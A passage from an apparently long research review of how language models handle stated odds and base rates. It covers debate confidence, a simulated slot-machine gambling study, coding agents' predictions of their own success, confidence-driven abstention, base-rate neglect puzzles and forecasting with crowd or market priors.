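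That sum describes the averages without explaining them, and a fixed habit does not fit the other conditions well. Debaters facing different models gave average ratings of 72.9 at the start and 83.3 at the end. If they tended to return to 70, their ratings should have stayed the same or fallen. A habit can explain the high opening ratings but not the rise, which must come from something in the exchange.

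Of these explanations, the prompt variants best support one-sided reasoning. Asking debaters to consider how the opponent could win reduced the rise by more than stating the odds did, but left their opening ratings high. This fits the view that the opening level and the later rise had different causes, and that the rise came from debaters focusing on the reasons they would win. The variants do not show whether the templates or the role contributed more to that one-sidedness, because Prasad and Nguyen did not try a neutral template. The request to consider how the opponent could win may instead have reduced the rise because debaters took it as a hint to be modest.

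### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts something different if one part of the experiment changes while the rest, including the stated 50 per cent, stays the same.

| Change | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Replace the "Why We Win" passages with equal space for reasons the debater might lose | The rise disappears if the templates cause it, and persists if the role does |
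| Show finished debates to a copy with no side, asking about the proposition's chances half the time and the opposition's the other half | The answers average 50 if the role causes the rise, and exceed 50 if models favour whichever side the question names |
| Ask debaters for their chance of losing | The number falls below 50 if they have grown more confident, and rises if they drift towards a habitual high number |
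| Repeat the stated odds just before each rating | The rise shrinks if the number fades as the text grows longer |
| Use versions of one model from before and after preference training | Only the later version drifts if this training is the cause |

The chance-of-losing question would be the easiest to add, since it changes a few words of the prompt. It would also reveal a debater that was rating the quality of its speech instead of its chance of winning, because that debater would give high numbers on both questions after a good speech.

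A further change would remove the need to average over sides. The researchers could tell the debaters that a fair coin toss will decide the winner, and then decide it that way. The speeches would carry no information about the result, so the correct rating would be 50 for every debater in every round. Each rating of 57 would be a mistake by itself, and a dozen ratings from one model would be much stronger evidence about that model than they are now. If the rise vanished, that would at least show that the models can distinguish a strong argument from a better chance of winning. If it persisted, neither side advantage nor private information could explain it.

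## Gambling games and work tasks with a known chance of success

A slot machine test avoids most of the difficulties of judging a debate. Chance alone decides each spin, the prompt can state the exact odds, and simple arithmetic gives the best action. Researchers can therefore check whether a model that is told its odds acts on them.

Suppose each spin wins with a probability of 30 per cent, and a win pays three times the stake. For a stake of *s* dollars, the expected change in the player's balance is:

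0.3 × 3s − s = −0.1s

Each dollar staked returns 90 cents on average, so a player who wants the highest average balance should stake nothing and leave. Betting would make money on average only if the chance of winning were above one third.

When spins are independent, a losing streak does not change the chance of winning the next one. If each spin has a 30 per cent chance of winning, four in a row all lose with a probability of 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent, and the fifth still has a 30 per cent chance. A player who distrusted the stated 30 per cent could treat the losses as evidence that the true chance is lower. A losing streak therefore doesn't justify a bigger bet unless the machine somehow makes up for past losses.

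### Bankruptcy at the slot machine

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six models play this game. The researchers use "addiction" to refer to patterns of behaviour that clinicians look for in gamblers, and do not claim that models feel cravings. Each model started with $100, saw its balance and past results, and chose each round whether to bet or stop. Every bet was $10 in half the games, while in the other half the model chose a stake from $5 to $100.

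The prompt could also include any combination of five additions: an instruction to the model to set itself a target balance, an instruction to maximise its reward, a hint at a hidden pattern, the threefold payout and the 30 per cent win rate. That makes 32 possible prompts, and each model played the game 50 times with each prompt under both betting rules.

| Model | Bankrupt, $10 bets | Bankrupt, chosen bets | Average loss, $10 bets | Average loss, chosen bets |
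|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% | $1.69 | $11.00 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% | $1.60 | $7.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $5.34 | $27.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% | $4.90 | $51.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $9.96 | $59.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 5.4% | $4.25 | $16.99 |

Every model did worse when it could choose its stake, but bankruptcy rates are a poor measure of how much worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash went bankrupt more than twice as often as Claude 3.5 Haiku but lost about half as much on average. Many of Gemini's bankruptcies came from a single large first bet, which also had a 30 per cent chance of tripling the money. Claude played an average of 27.5 rounds, with an expected loss of 10 per cent of the stake in each.

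Larger permitted bets do not fully explain the difference. In a further test with three of the models, Lee and colleagues set the same maximum bet for both betting rules. One group had to stake the maximum every round, and the other could stake anything up to it. Averaged over the three models, the group with a choice went bankrupt more often at all four maximums tested, by between 7 and 45 percentage points. Every prompt stated the payout and the win rate, but also included the hint about a hidden pattern, which gave the models some reason to doubt that the spins were independent.

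### What stating the odds changed

Eight of the 32 prompts gave both numbers needed to work out that the game loses money. Lee and colleagues compared how often four of the models went bankrupt under those eight prompts and under the other 24 when they could choose their bets.

| Model | Payout and win rate both stated | One or neither stated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.2% | 20.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32.2% | 16.6% |
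| Gemma 2 9B | 7.5% | 4.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.0% | 70.1% |

Models given both odds figures went bankrupt more often, by about 8 percentage points on average. Lee and colleagues attributed this to longer prompts, because bankruptcy rose with the number of additions to the prompt, whatever their kind. Among prompts with the same number of additions, those with both odds figures had bankruptcy rates 5 to 8 percentage points lower than the rest.

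That second comparison is misleading. Among prompts with four additions, those that state both odds figures leave out one of the target, the instruction to maximise and the hint about a pattern, while the others contain all three. Since the target and the instruction to maximise raised bankruptcy most, the lower rate may only mean that the odds raised it less than the additions they replaced. The simple comparison in the table avoids this problem because the other three additions appear equally often on both sides. It suggests that adding the odds to an otherwise identical prompt did not reduce bankruptcy and may have led the models to take more risks.

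However, it does not isolate the effect of stating the win rate. The payout line tended to increase risky play, perhaps because a threefold prize sounds attractive, and this could have hidden a benefit from stating the 30 per cent win rate.

Telling the models what the odds implied worked much better. In a separate experiment with a $70 maximum, Lee and colleagues added a statement that the game had a negative expected value and that stopping at once was the best choice by that measure. When the models chose their own bets, the bankruptcy rate fell from 32 to 2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 15 to 0 for Gemma and from 82 to 47 for Llama, which often kept playing despite the statement. The two GPT models never went bankrupt in this experiment, with or without the statement. The models may have just obeyed a hint to stop, but the result suggests that some of them had failed to work out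 the conclusion from the odds.

A model could also have a reason to bet even if it judges the odds correctly. If it has set itself the sole goal of reaching $200, stopping at $100 guarantees failure, while a single $50 bet reaches the target 30 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues tested the effect of targets in a second game, whose prompt states every probability. In one version, the player can take a 10 per cent chance of nine times the stake, a 25 per cent chance of 3.6 times, a 50 per cent chance of 1.8 times, or the money back. Each gamble returns 90 cents on the dollar on average. Across the six models, about 19 per cent of games ended in bankruptcy without the instruction to set a target and about 36 per cent with it.

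However, models often raised their targets during play, in 48 to 50 per cent of games by a broad count and in 25 to 37 per cent when Lee and colleagues counted only goals that the models stated outright. A player who plans to stop at $200 can defend a risky bet as a chance to reach it, but one who raises the target along the way keeps taking risks and may never cash out.

### Losing streaks and the wish to recover losses

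After a single loss, models that chose their own stakes raised the share of their balance that they bet by 58 per cent on average, compared with 10 per cent for models with fixed bets. With fixed bets, the share rose only because the balance shrank, since $10 is a bigger share of $90 than of $100. The 58 per cent figure overstates how much the models chased their losses, because any fall in the share was counted as zero. A player who doubled the share after half of all losses and halved it after the other half would score 50 per cent.

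An experiment on Llama gives better evidence. The model went bankrupt more because it kept playing than because it bet large amounts. When it had to keep the stake it chose at the start, it went bankrupt in 5 per cent of games. When it could choose a new stake each round, under the same $70 maximum, it went bankrupt in 85 per cent, although its average stake was slightly smaller. With changeable stakes, it bet again after its first loss in every game, compared with 45 per cent of games with a fixed stake, and played about 16 rounds instead of two.

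Some models also read meaning into streaks even when told the odds. Claude 3.5 Haiku, told that its win rate was 30 per cent, wrote that three losses in a row suggested "a potential cold streak". At that win rate, three spins in a row will all lose 34 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1-mini, also told the win rate, wrote after three losses that a player might be tempted to bet more to recover the money faster, and warned that this could use up the funds. Lee and colleagues picked these remarks from high-risk games as illustrations, so the remarks don't show how common such reasoning is. A keyword search found more talk of recovering losses in five of the six models when they could choose their stakes, but no human readers checked the search's rules.

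The two remarks suggest different faults. A belief in cold streaks is a mistake about probability, though it gives the model a reason to stop. A model that wants to win its money back can still believe, correctly, that the next spin has a 30 per cent chance of winning. Bets alone don't show which fault a model has, so a better experiment would ask it for the chance of winning before each bet. If it answered 30 per cent every time and kept betting, the fault would lie in its aims or its arithmetic rather than its understanding of the stated odds.

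### Models' predictions of their own success

In real work tasks, the relevant odds depend on the model's own ability. A developer could tell the model its measured success rate, show it its past results, or ask it to guess its chance of success without either. Most studies have used the last approach.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models as coding agents, which read files, edit code and run commands over many steps. Each model attempted 100 difficult software repairs. Separate copies of the same model then estimated the chance of success, either from the task description and existing code alone or after seeing the finished repair. Other copies had to search the repair for bugs before answering.

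| Model | Actual success | Estimate before the work | Estimate after the work | Estimate after a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

These errors are far larger than the 7-point overestimate in debates where models knew their odds were even. Seeing the finished work did little to help the models tell good repairs from bad ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one successful and one failed repair, GPT-5.2-Codex would give the successful one a higher chance of success 62 per cent of the time before doing the work and 58 per cent afterwards, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The other two models also did slightly worse after seeing the repair, although 100 tasks are too few to establish differences this small.

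Predicting a model's measured success rate for every task would have beaten all the estimates that Kaddour and colleagues scored by average squared error, a common measure on which 0 is perfect. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded on 35 per cent of its tasks, so a forecaster who gave each one a 35 per cent chance would score 0.35 × 0.65, or about 0.23. The model's own best score was 0.31. The same method would score 0.17 for Gemini 3 Pro, whose own best was 0.51, and 0.20 for Claude Opus 4.5, whose own best was 0.26. These calculations take the success rate from the same tasks they score, but a rate measured on earlier tasks of the same kind should do nearly as well.

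Searching for bugs lowered the models' estimates, much as asking debaters how their opponent could win limited the growth of their confidence. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 11 points on good repairs and 12 points on bad ones, so it became less optimistic but no better at telling them apart. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 lowered their estimates more on bad repairs, as they should after a useful check, but the difference was not statistically significant for either model.

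Kaddour and colleagues also had copies judge unfinished attempts. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58 per cent a quarter of the way through to 17 per cent at three quarters, which is below its true success rate. The estimate fell by an average of 46 points on attempts that succeeded and 38 on attempts that failed, so the fall was not a response to signs of failure.

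By contrast, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked on a software task, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic estimated their chance of success after every step of their work on a set of about 500 tasks. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than the rest.

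The studies' different wording may matter as much as their different models and tasks. Kaddour and colleagues asked a fresh copy of the model to inspect someone else's progress for signs of confusion, while Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work. An agent that has just written a fix resembles a debater that has just written a speech. In both studies the average estimate moved in a direction that the results did not justify, and neither rising nor falling confidence is a general rule for long tasks.

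*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that when models rated their own skill from a description of a prediction task, the ratings were also comparatively unreliable guides to how well they did. Their answers on individual cases were better guides, because the models were more accurate where they gave more extreme probabilities.

### Learning from a record of past results

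Barkan and colleagues also tested whether a record of past results corrects these guesses. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. For each one, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. An accepted contract earned $1 if the solution was correct and lost $1 if it was wrong. After each accepted contract, the model was told whether its code had worked, and the whole history stayed in the prompt.

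The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve exactly half. They took one group of tasks that every model had solved and another that every model had failed, then used all 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks once each. A model could therefore learn from earlier results that about half the tasks were solvable, but not whether the next one was. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, as would one that declined them all. A model that accepted only the tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

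Every model remained overconfident, with average predictions above 50 per cent even at the ninth contract. Eight results should move a firmly held estimate only part of the way, so this does not by itself show a failure to update. GPT-4.1's profits stayed near zero and its predictions hardly moved, which is harder to justify because the prompt described accepting a contract and failing as a sign of overconfidence.

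Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half of those offered, and its profits rose. It had become no better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, but declining more contracts is enough to make money if a model has some ability to tell them apart. For example, a model that accepts half of the contracts and solves 65 per cent of those earns 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.35), or 15 cents per contract offered. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable, mainly by declining more work.

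Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions changed far more than its stated estimates, which fell only somewhat. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion. A player that accepts these even-money contracts only when its chance of success is above 70 per cent, instead of 50, is treating a lost dollar as about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as important as a dollar gained. Another explanation is that the model's stated estimates were too high and its decisions partly corrected for this. Both explanations predict the same choices, which matter more than the estimates to someone who uses the model.

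In all the models tested, a cut-off on the stated estimate correctly predicted most decisions, so Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were approximately rational and the estimates were at fault. This test is lenient, because the researchers chose each cut-off afterwards to best fit the decisions, and a model that accepts nearly everything would pass whatever its estimates. The models also wrote the estimate and the decision on the same line, which encourages the two to agree. The models could not reason privately first, because the researchers had to stop them from solving the task before predicting.

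Neither Barkan and colleagues nor Kaddour and colleagues gave a model its measured success rate as a number. The contract test could easily be extended to do this by comparing three groups of models. One would see the eight past results, another would read "you can solve half of the contracts in this series", and a third would get neither. The debate results suggest that the sentence would bring first estimates close to 50 per cent. It is less certain that the models would also decline more work, since stating the odds helped so little at the slot machine. A list of results has the advantage over a rate of showing what sort of task went wrong.

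### Whether confidence controls the decision to answer

Estimates and decisions can match without one causing the other. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested for a causal link by changing a model's internal activity. They first asked the model 1,000 four-choice factual questions and measured the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

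GPT-4o answered 63.7 per cent of the questions correctly when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6 per cent of the questions and answered 69.1 per cent of the rest correctly. Its earlier confidence was a much better predictor of whether it would abstain than the difficulty of the question was. At a confidence of about 77 per cent, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. The prompt falsely warned that some questions might have no correct answer, which may have made the model more cautious than its confidence alone would have.

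Kumaran and colleagues intervened on Gemma 3 27B, whose internal activity outsiders can inspect and alter. They measured how its activity differed between questions where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and questions where that preference was weak. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model worked on new questions. The model abstained on 66.5 per cent of questions under the strongest adjustment towards low confidence, and on 7.0 per cent under the strongest adjustment towards high confidence.

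This is good evidence that something inside the model controls abstention, but weaker evidence that the model's confidence in being right does so. The researchers built the push from the gap between the model's preferences for answering and for abstaining, so the push may simply change how inclined the model is to abstain. They attribute about two thirds of the effect to a shift of confidence from the abstention option to the real answers. But "confidence" in an option here means the probability that the model will write that option's number, and the model writes the most probable number, so this explanation nearly restates the result. The earlier finding is more independent because it used confidence measured before the model had the option to abstain.

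Lee and colleagues ran a similar test on the two smallest models from the slot-machine study. A model's internal activity partly predicted how aggressively it would bet. Pushing the activity in the direction used for that prediction did not change the bets, but pushing it in a direction built from the difference between bold and cautious bets did. Information about risk can evidently be present in a model without controlling its behavior.

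Kumaran and colleagues also told models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a required level, such as 70 per cent. They conclude that models use their confidence to follow such a rule, but the wording of the prompt mattered a good deal. With the original prompt, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5 per cent of questions until the required level reached 80 per cent. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept one that made the model abstain every time at a required level of 100 per cent.

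The betting odds a model offers on its answers can imply a different level of confidence from the one it reports. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2025) asked three 2024 models for both their confidence and fair betting odds on their answers to causal reasoning questions. GPT-4-turbo reported confidence of at least 95 per cent on 78 per cent of the questions, which would justify odds of 19 to 1 or better. Yet it offered even odds on 22 per cent of the questions and lower odds on the rest. Pawitan and Holmes note that the models interpreted the word "odds" differently, so misunderstanding the question may explain much of the contradiction.

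Changing the penalty for wrong answers tests more directly whether models act on their confidence. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses *k* points and abstaining scores zero. A model with a probability *p* of being right should answer only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*), which is 50 per cent for a one-point penalty and 80 per cent for a four-point penalty. The penalty is not evidence about the answer, so raising it should affect whether the model answers but not how confident it is. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models' average stated confidence stayed stable as the penalty rose, but that they failed to abstain when their confidence in an answer was below the threshold, and scored less than they would have by following it. In the contract test, by contrast, the models' decisions fitted their estimates, but the estimates were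 too high.

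## Base rates in textbook problems and in forecasting

Lee and colleagues told models a slot machine's win rate and gave them no other evidence about the next spin. Most practical questions involve both a general rate and some evidence about the specific case, and the model has to combine them. Psychologists have given people such problems since the 1970s, and researchers began giving the same problems to chatbots soon after chatbots appeared.

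### Base-rate neglect and the mammography problem

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky demonstrated base-rate neglect, the tendency to give base rates too little weight, in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). They told some participants that a set of personality sketches described 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others the reverse. The two groups gave nearly the same estimates of how likely a given sketch was to describe an engineer. They seemed to judge by how closely the sketch resembled a typical engineer, a shortcut Kahneman and Tversky called representativeness. Maya Bar-Hillel, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (1980), argued that people ignore a base rate when it seems less relevant than the other evidence, and combine the two when they seem equally relevant.

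The best-known medical version concerns breast cancer screening. Suppose that 1 per cent of the women screened have cancer, and that a mammogram detects 80 per cent of cancers but gives a false alarm for 9.6 per cent of women without cancer. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of them test positive. About 95 of the other 990 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, and the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is about 7.8 per cent.

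A wrong answer often shows which mistake the solver made. Someone who answers 80 per cent has given the detection rate, which is the chance of a positive result given cancer, instead of the chance of cancer given a positive result. Someone who answers 1 per cent has ignored the test. Someone who assumes a 50 per cent chance of cancer before the test and then calculates correctly will get 89 per cent.

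### Chatbots in 2023

Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, gave a mammography problem to three chatbots. ChatGPT-3.5 used Bayes' rule and got the right answer in March 2023 but gave a wrong one in August. Google's Bard repeated the prevalence from the prompt in March but calculated the right answer in August. GPT-4, tested only in August, was correct. With so few questions, the changes may be ordinary variation between replies. Talboy and Fuller also told each chatbot to imagine being a human without reference materials and allowed it to guess, which may have encouraged human mistakes.

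Talboy and Fuller then took the numbers out of the problem but still asked for a numerical answer. Both GPT models answered 10 per cent, which the paper describes as the rate of the disease, and Bard answered 80 per cent, the detection rate. The paper gives 7.7 per cent as the correct answer, but that cannot be right if the base rate is 10 per cent, because a positive result from a useful test raises the chance of disease above its base rate. The paper may have mistaken 10 women in 1,000, which is 1 per cent, for 10 per cent.

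Another question from Talboy and Fuller has a faulty answer key. It describes a shy, helpful man called Steve and asks how likely he is to hold each of five jobs, including librarian. They say all five are equally likely because the prompt gives no base rates. But the description is some evidence. A model should also use any rough information it has about how many people work in each job, because treating the jobs as equally common neglects base rates.

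### Calculation and resemblance

Li and Rui (2024), in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, tested for base-rate neglect without having to decide how informative a description is. They told the model that psychologists had written descriptions of 100 professors, of whom 75 taught computer science and 25 taught humanities. A second version of the prompt reversed the numbers. The model then read a description of one professor, Jason, and gave the probability that he was a computer scientist.

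Let D be the likelihood ratio of the description. The prior odds are 3 in the first version and one third in the second, so the two posterior odds should differ by a factor of:

(3 × D) ÷ (⅓ × D) = 9

The factor should be 9 for any description, because D cancels. The table shows the average answers of three of the six models, in per cent, first with 75 computer scientists in the sample and then with 25.

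| Description of Jason | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of neither field | 75, then 25 | 75, then 25 | 71, then 27 |
| Typical of a computer scientist | 78, then 74 | 76, then 65 | 89, then 76 |
| Typical of a humanities scholar | 24, then 24 | 21, then 17 | 24, then 20 |

Most of the models correctly returned the base rate when the description gave no clue, but they almost ignored it when the description fitted a stereotype. GPT-4o's answer of 78 per cent corresponds to odds of about 3.5 to 1, so with only 25 computer scientists in the sample it should have answered 28 per cent, but it answered 74 per cent.

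The weight people give the base rate depends less on the description than GPT-4o's does. In the human studies that Li and Rui use for comparison, the base rates were 70 and 30 per cent, so people's odds should have differed by a factor of 5.4 between the two. They differed by a factor of about 2, whichever kind of description people had read. On a logarithmic scale, where the effects of the base rate and the description add together, people gave the base rate between 40 and 50 per cent of its proper weight. GPT-4o gave it full weight when the description was uninformative, and about a tenth of its proper weight when the description fitted a typical computer scientist.

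Changing one word of the prompt could reverse this. When Li and Rui asked the models to "compute" the probability instead of to "indicate" it, or asked for a "posterior probability", the models worked through Bayes' rule step by step, which shows that they already could do the calculation. Li and Rui suggest that models learn the calculation from worked exercises in their training data and learn to judge by resemblance from training on human preferences, but they did not test this.

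A harder version gave no numbers. It described a student, Adam, in terms that suited agricultural and veterinary science, the smallest of three fields. Five models rated that field the most probable, and their probabilities almost perfectly matched their ratings of how closely Adam resembled students in each field. This is not clearly a mistake, since a description written to suit one field may be strong evidence for it. Li and Rui argue that the description was weak evidence because the models' answers to separate questions implied a likelihood ratio near 1. This shows that the models' answers were inconsistent with each other, but their final answers could still be right.

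When prompted more and more insistently to apply Bayes' rule to Adam, GPT-4o used figures between 10 and 30 per cent for the share of students in his field, although it gave 2 to 4 per cent when asked directly. A model that can state a base rate when asked may still fail to use it in a calculation, which is a good reason to put the number in the prompt.

### Warnings and unfamiliar stories

Warning a model about base-rate neglect might help prevent it. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote 205 multiple-choice questions for *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, each built around a common error of judgement, including 40 about base rates. GPT-4 answered 33.2 per cent of the whole set correctly without help, 68.3 per cent when the prompt asked it to define cognitive bias and look for examples in its reasoning, and 79.0 per cent when the prompt named the bias the question was meant to trigger.

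These scores cover all eight kinds of error, so the gain on base rates alone may have been larger or smaller. The best prompt also told the model which bias the question tested, and a user who knew that would have little need for the model's help. GPT-4o could sometimes identify the bias itself, naming the exact one in 65 per cent of the questions when Zhong and colleagues asked it to. When the prompt named the bias and let GPT-4 decline to answer, its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose to 93.5 per cent. But it got 3.9 per cent wrong, and if that figure is a share of all the questions, it must have left about 40 per cent of them unanswered.

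Language models may also succeed on a famous puzzle because it is famous. Peruchini and Teixeira (2024), in *Analyzing Large language models chatbots*, tested this with a related error, the belief that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them alone. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate, and judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. In a version with only those two options, ChatGPT-3.5 gave the right answer 98.5 per cent of the time and Gemini 92.6 per cent, often mentioning the original experiment.

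Peruchini and Teixeira then wrote a puzzle with the same logic about Mary, a vegetarian science student who might be either a waitress or both a waitress and an environmental activist. ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy fell to 42.6 per cent and Gemini's to 58.8 per cent. Both were free chatbots from early 2024, so their scores matter less today than the size of the drop, which shows that a correct answer to a published puzzle can be weak evidence that a chatbot will solve the next one.

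### Tests published since 2025

More recent papers differ on whether base-rate neglect persists. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) asked each of twelve models ten classic questions about beliefs, 100 times per question. One of the ten concerned base rates. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten questions, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight each, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro to two. Telling the models to think like a rational investor modestly improved their answers.

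*Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter, 2024) lists base-rate neglect among the flaws that persist across generations of models. It proposes a theory of why models make such errors but reports no new test. The two positions are compatible if, as in Li and Rui's experiments, a model calculates when a question looks like a probability exercise and otherwise judges by resemblance.

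*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pools base-rate errors with three other kinds of error in judgement. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B answered each question with and without the feature meant to cause the bias, and the feature moved their answers by an average of 2.7 to 7.7 points on a 100-point scale. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out in this average. Prompts meant to remove the bias lowered accuracy on these questions by 4.4 per cent.

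Huang and colleagues used some poor advice on base rates. In a later part of the study, where they looked for traces of bias in the models' internal activity, the prompt meant to counter errors of judgement included the statement that earlier examples of similar situations "do not reliably predict future performance". A base rate is the frequency of similar cases, so a model that followed this advice would neglect base rates more.

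An experiment on gender and occupation has a different weakness. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The models estimated which person was the doctor, then estimated again after learning that one of the two had performed surgery. They also estimated how many male and female doctors and nurses perform surgery, so Vitali and Banaji could apply Bayes' rule to each model's own figures.

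Both models came close to the Bayesian answer, but in at least 99 per cent of trials they estimated that no nurses perform surgery. On that estimate, whoever operated must be the doctor, and the Bayesian answer is 100 per cent whatever the prior was. A model that did not use base rates at all would therefore also have passed. The order of the questions still affected Claude's answers, which were always 100 per cent when it had estimated the rates of surgery first but had a median of 95 per cent when it had not.

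Vitali and Banaji also described a person who had reasoned in the same way, and the models judged that person's competence and morality harshly, more harshly than people did. A model may therefore calculate with a base rate and still fault a person for using one when the rate concerns a social group.

All of these tests used models released between 2023 and early 2025. Language models have since become much better at mathematics, so few current ones are likely to get the arithmetic of the mammography problem wrong. Familiar puzzles like this one mostly test arithmetic, because they give the base rate, the evidence and the question in one prompt, and the model has to use the rate only once. The debaters in Prasad and Nguyen's experiment had to take account of a 50 per cent chance of winning through three speeches, and they were neither given a likelihood ratio nor told to compute anything.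 A model could therefore solve every textbook problem and still become too confident of winning as a debate goes on.

### The probability of disease before and after a test

Doctors call the chance of a disease before a test the pre-test probability and the chance afterwards the post-test probability. The mammography problem gives the pre-test probability, but in a clinic the doctor has to estimate it from the patient's age, symptoms and history. Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, compared a language model with clinicians on both probabilities. They note that clinicians are often bad at combining the statistics they are given and at judging realistic cases. A model could therefore do better than clinicians and still give estimates that were far from the truth.

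*Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* rejects the shortcut of reading a pre-test probability from a model's next-word probabilities instead of asking for an estimate. Its subtitle is "next-word probability is not pre-test probability". Mondal and colleagues' hospital worker example, in which the two methods disagreed, also suggests that they are not interchangeable.

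The right base rate also depends on the population the patient comes from. *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance* examines how including prior probabilities in the prompt affects radiological diagnoses. Much of the earlier evidence on such diagnoses came from quizzes in medical journals, and GPT-4 solved 170 of 313 cases in one series. Journals have reason to choose unusual cases for a quiz, so a rare disease is more probable there than in an ordinary clinic. A model that scored well by favouring rare diseases would diagnose them too often in the clinic, unless someone told it which population the patients came from and it adjusted its answers.

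### Asking forecasters to start from a base rate

Forecasting questions about real events don't usually state a base rate, and skilled human forecasters often begin by looking for one. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested whether telling a model to do the same helps. They asked four models 100 yes-or-no questions about late 2024, using a plain prompt and 37 variations on it. They scored the forecasts by average squared error, known as the Brier score. Answering 50 per cent every time scores 0.25, and the four models scored between 0.208 and 0.227.

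| Instruction added to the plain prompt | Change in Brier score (negative is better) | Average distance of forecasts from 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Consider how often the event happens in similar cases | −0.014 | 15.2 points |
| Start from the historical base rate, then adjust | −0.011 | 15.9 points |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 | 17.2 points |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 19.9 points |

The two instructions about frequency improved the score by 5 or 6 per cent, but the evidence for these gains is weak. They were statistically significant in a simple analysis that treated the forecasts as independent, but not in the main analysis, which accounted for all four models answering the same questions. In a second study, which added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, combining the base-rate instruction with step-by-step reasoning made no difference to accuracy.

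The instruction to use Bayesian reasoning worsened the score by about 14 per cent. It moved forecasts furthest from 50, compared with an average distance of 13.4 points under the plain prompt. Step-by-step reasoning also moved forecasts further from 50 but, if anything, improved them, so distance from 50 alone does not explain the worse score. The models may have made up likelihood ratios and relied on them, or counted the same fact several times. Consistent with this, a prompt in the second study that had models estimate odds under several invented conditions worsened the score by 0.023.

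For these prompts, the models had to recall a base rate, and recall can be unreliable. GPT-4o, for example, gave varying figures for Adam's field. Stating the base rate in the prompt avoids this problem.

### Supplying the forecast of a crowd or a market

The median forecast of a crowd, or the price in a betting market, can serve as a prior. If a contract pays a dollar when an event happens, a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 70 per cent. In an earlier study, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger and co-authors showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast. Seeing it made the models' forecasts 17 to 28 per cent more accurate, but averaging the human median with the forecast each model had made beforehand was more accurate still.

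Mixing in a weaker forecaster can help. Suppose a crowd forecasts 50 per cent on every question, and a model forecasts 80 per cent on half of them and 20 per cent on the rest. The event happens 60 per cent of the time when the model forecasts 80, and 40 per cent of the time when it forecasts 20. The model is badly overconfident, but its forecasts contain information that the crowd's do not.

| Forecast | Brier score |
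|---|---|
| Model alone (80 or 20) | 0.280 |
| Crowd alone (50) | 0.250 |
| Plain average (65 or 35) | 0.2425 |
| Two parts crowd to one part model (60 or 40) | 0.240 |

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, give the general rule. Write g for the outside forecast, f for the model's and y for the outcome, which is 1 or 0. The best mixture and the improvement it brings are:

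best mixture = g + λ(f − g), where λ = −M ÷ A

improvement in Brier score = M² ÷ A

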